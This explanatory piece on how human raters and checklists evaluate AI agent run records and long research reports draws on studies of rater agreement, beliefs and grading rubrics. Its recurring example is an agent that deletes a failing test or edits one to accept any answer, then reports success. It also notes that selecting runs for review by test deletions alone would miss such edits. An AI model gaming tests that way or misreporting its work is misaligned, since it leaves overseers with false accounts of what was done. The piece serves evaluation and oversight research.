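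The item "Deleted the test in order to pass" is riskier than it looks because raters have to judge the agent's purpose, and Knobe's results suggest that they are more likely to say yes if they blame the agent. "Wrote that the test was failing, then deleted it" covers some of the same cases, and raters can check it against the record alone.

Software allows an unusually good check, because the company can restore the deleted test and run it on the new code. If the test passes, the deletion hid no failure. If it fails, either the code is wrong or the test is obsolete, and someone who knows the shop has to decide which.

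Simple descriptions can also help identify which runs an expert should review. If an agent deletes a test in 200 of 10,000 runs and an expert needs ten minutes for each, reviewing those 200 takes about 33 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all of them. But selecting runs this way would miss any in which the agent kept the test and changed its expected answer.

### Choosing which facts to report

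Two different summaries of the agent's run could each contain only true statements. One is "The agent fixed the calculation, removed an outdated test and confirmed that the rest pass", assuming the test was outdated. The other is "The agent deleted a failing test and then reported success." Raters who agreed on every fact could still choose either one, because a record with hundreds of steps contains far more facts than anyone can report. Raters have to judge which facts are relevant, and that depends on what the reader cares about.

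On a checklist, the person who writes the items makes that judgment. For the research-report benchmark of Sharma and colleagues, three experts worked on each prompt and its criteria. One wrote them, a second sent them back for changes until satisfied, and a third reviewed the result. The experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. The whole project took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours for each of the 101 prompts.

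The experts also gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 meant that a report without the feature was fundamentally flawed, and negative weights marked faults. Many criteria covered things that the prompt didn't ask for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment. In typical reports from three 2025 research systems, 45% to 50% of failures were failures to meet such unstated requirements or to connect information from different sources. Two experts could easily disagree about what a well-informed reader expects, and even a grader that applied their list perfectly wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

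### Qualities that belong to the whole

Some faults don't appear in any single passage. A report might say on page 3 that a trial had 200 patients and on page 17 that it had 2,000. A rater who checks one page at a time could approve both. Similarly, an agent might have permission to read a customer file, write a summary and post on a public page, yet cause serious harm by doing all three in a row. DxHF, which breaks replies into separate claims, can miss problems with tone and coherence for the same reason.

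A developer can write an item about the whole text, such as "draws the studies together instead of listing them". Rating that item is closer to evaluation, because the rater has to decide how much connection between the studies is enough.

Checking items separately can also make graders overlook the whole. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested this by taking replies that met every criterion on an expert rubric and editing each one slightly so that it broke one or more specific criteria. They then asked two language models to identify exactly which criteria each reply broke. Each criterion belonged to a broader heading, and showing the models those headings along with the criterion raised the share of fully correct answers in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. In one comparison, for replies with a single broken criterion, the share rose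 from 26.8% to 30.8%.

Results were worse in all six comparisons when the grader judged the headings first and then checked individual criteria only under the headings that seemed to have a problem. If the grader wrongly approved a heading, it never checked the criteria below it. The broad judgment was more useful as background than as a filter. Even the best method found exactly the right set of faults less than half the time, and the experiment didn't include human raters.

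### Features that change value

Deleting a test is good in one version of the delivery example and bad in the other. Whether a thick term praises or criticizes can also depend on context. "Frugal" is normally a compliment, but Blackburn points out that it is a criticism of somebody whose main job is to be hospitable. Calling a short reply "frugal" may likewise be praise or criticism.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by writing separate criteria for each prompt. For example, mentioning a topic is usually harmless, but it is a fault if the user asked for a summary that leaves that topic out. This approach works when the prompt contains the relevant context, but it works less well for agents, because whether a deletion is good or bad may depend on company plans that aren't in the agent's instructions or its record.

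The value of some features also depends on other features. Gemini's research system averaged 111 citations per report, of which 81% were accurate, while Perplexity's averaged 31, of which 90% were accurate. Gemini's reports therefore averaged roughly 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity's. A student looking for further reading and a lawyer who has to rely on every citation could agree on these counts, yet the student might prefer Gemini's report and the lawyer Perplexity's.

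### What raters believe about the system

When a record doesn't explain why an agent did something, raters have to guess, and their guesses will depend on what they think of the agent. A rater who has seen many agents cheat may read a deleted test as tampering, while one who trusts the agent may assume the test was out of date.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of the car. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for mistakes.

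People who had seen the car crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would lean further towards caution about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

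The result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the data checks, and the researchers analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. These exclusions could have increased or reduced the difference between the groups. The experiment also measured preferences, which are evaluative. Beliefs about the car should affect ratings of "passed within a metre of the cyclist" less than ratings of "drove safely", but the experiment included no items like these.

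Raters may be right to consider what an agent can do. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to prefer it and then steers imperfectly may go over the edge. The best preferences are therefore those that suit the agent's abilities after training.

Under idealised conditions, the researchers prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best attainable by at most

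δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is how much the agent values a reward that comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, an error of 0.1 can cost up to 1 point. If γ is 0.99, it can cost up to 10, so errors may matter more in long tasks.

They also trained agents on simulated preferences in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. Agents usually got higher returns when the simulated rater had the correct belief about how often their moves were random, but not always. When the agent always moved as it intended, preferences based on the correct belief gave an average return of 7.9, compared with 1.7 when the rater expected 30% of moves to be random. When half the moves were random, the correct belief gave −7.4 and assuming no random moves gave −8.5. But when 10% of moves were random, the correct belief gave only 1.5, while wrongly assuming none were random gave 3.1.

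Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on. That makes sense when raters choose what the agent should do. For descriptive ratings, it is probably better to hide which model produced the record and let raters answer "can't tell from the record", so that they don't have to fill gaps with their opinion of the model.

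### How well people agree on agent records and long reports

Experts can agree closely about what went wrong in an agent's record if they first work out the categories together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues read roughly 150 records of several AI agents working together and defined 14 kinds of failure. Their annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The categories include disobeying the task specification and taking actions that don't match the agent's own reasoning. Sharma and colleagues cite these two as accounting for 11% and 14% of failures.

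Those categories both describe a fault and criticise it, so annotators can evidently agree closely on items that aren't purely descriptive. But these annotators had refined the definitions through repeated comparison and discussion, so their kappa measures how well a small group of experts can apply a scheme they helped to develop. New contractors with only the written definitions might agree much less.

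For long reports, Sharma and colleagues had people check 303 reports, one from each of three systems for every prompt. The best grader models fell at least 12 points short of the best agreement between people, which implies that people can reach a macro F1 of nearly 0.9 on yes/no criteria. This is encouraging for separate criteria, but the comparison covers only whether a report meets them, not whether different experts would have written the same ones.

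### Definitions, quotations, summaries and overall ratings

The most obvious fix for a vague item is an operational definition of what raters should look for and how to check it. For example, "deleted a test that fails when restored" is much clearer than "tampered with the tests". Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement on hate speech, and short examples helped the graders of research reports.

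Careful wording may not be enough, though. Qian and colleagues had a language model write criteria with and without instructions to make them valid, stable and good at distinguishing replies. Graders picked the better of two replies 48.1% of the time without the instructions and only 48.4% with them. Accuracy reached 49.9% when the researchers also tested possible revisions on six replies of varying quality and kept the revisions that worked best. With 750 pairs of replies and all the results near 50%, these differences could be due to chance.

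The finding was clearer for a version that chose revisions only by how they performed in the trial. Its criteria were the most stable and distinguished replies best, but 18% of the chosen revisions didn't fit the task. A developer who tests definitions on real agent records should therefore also ask someone who knows the work whether each definition still measures the right thing.

Asking raters to quote the passage behind each answer makes disagreements easier to understand. In the TED talk study, one sentence said that biologists get "furious" with the speaker because there is "absolutely" no evidence of life beyond Earth. The two students' answers differed because one labelled "furious" and the other labelled "absolutely". Imamovic and colleagues recommend marking the expression that prompted each label. For the deleted test, a rater could cite the step in which the agent removed it and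 the test run just before that step.

But quotation doesn't remove the disagreement. In a 2012 study of book reviews that Imamovic and colleagues describe, two annotators marked evaluative expressions directly. Their agreement had an F-score of about 0.70 on which expressions to mark, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on what kind of evaluation each one was. A quotation can also support a fact without showing that the fact matters, and raters can't quote a step that the agent should have taken but didn't.

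AI-written summaries would save the most time, since few people can read hundreds of steps carefully. The evidence on them is indirect and not very reassuring. When the three models in the TED talk study labelled kinds of evaluation, on average 78% to 87% of their labels were right, but they found only 22% to 31% of the labels the linguist had given. A summary with the same pattern would contain few false statements but omit most of what mattered. These were mid-sized open models prompted to be cautious, so stronger ones may miss less. But any summary determines which facts raters see, and raters who read only the summary will all miss what it omits, so the omission won't show up as disagreement between them.

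Summaries are safer when used as an index, with each statement linked to the step it describes. Software would list certain events, such as deleted files, whether or not the summary mentions them. Raters could read some records in full so that the developer could measure how often the summary changes their answers.

An overall rating collected alongside the checklist can catch faults in the output as a whole, and such ratings improved the rankings of translation systems. A more elaborate formula for combining the checklist answers is unlikely to catch those faults. Qian and colleagues tried four ways of combining the same graders' answers to the same criteria. Accuracy varied by only 1.0 point for one grader and 1.9 points for the other, and none of the four methods could add information that the criteria had left out.

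The overall rating should come from people who haven't seen the checklist, and it is most useful where it conflicts with the checklist. For example, an agent's run might pass every item, but an engineer who reads the whole record gives it 2 out of 5. The engineer explains that the agent kept all 42 tests but changed one to accept any delivery charge. The developer can then add "changed what a test expects" to the checklist and search earlier records for the same kind of change.
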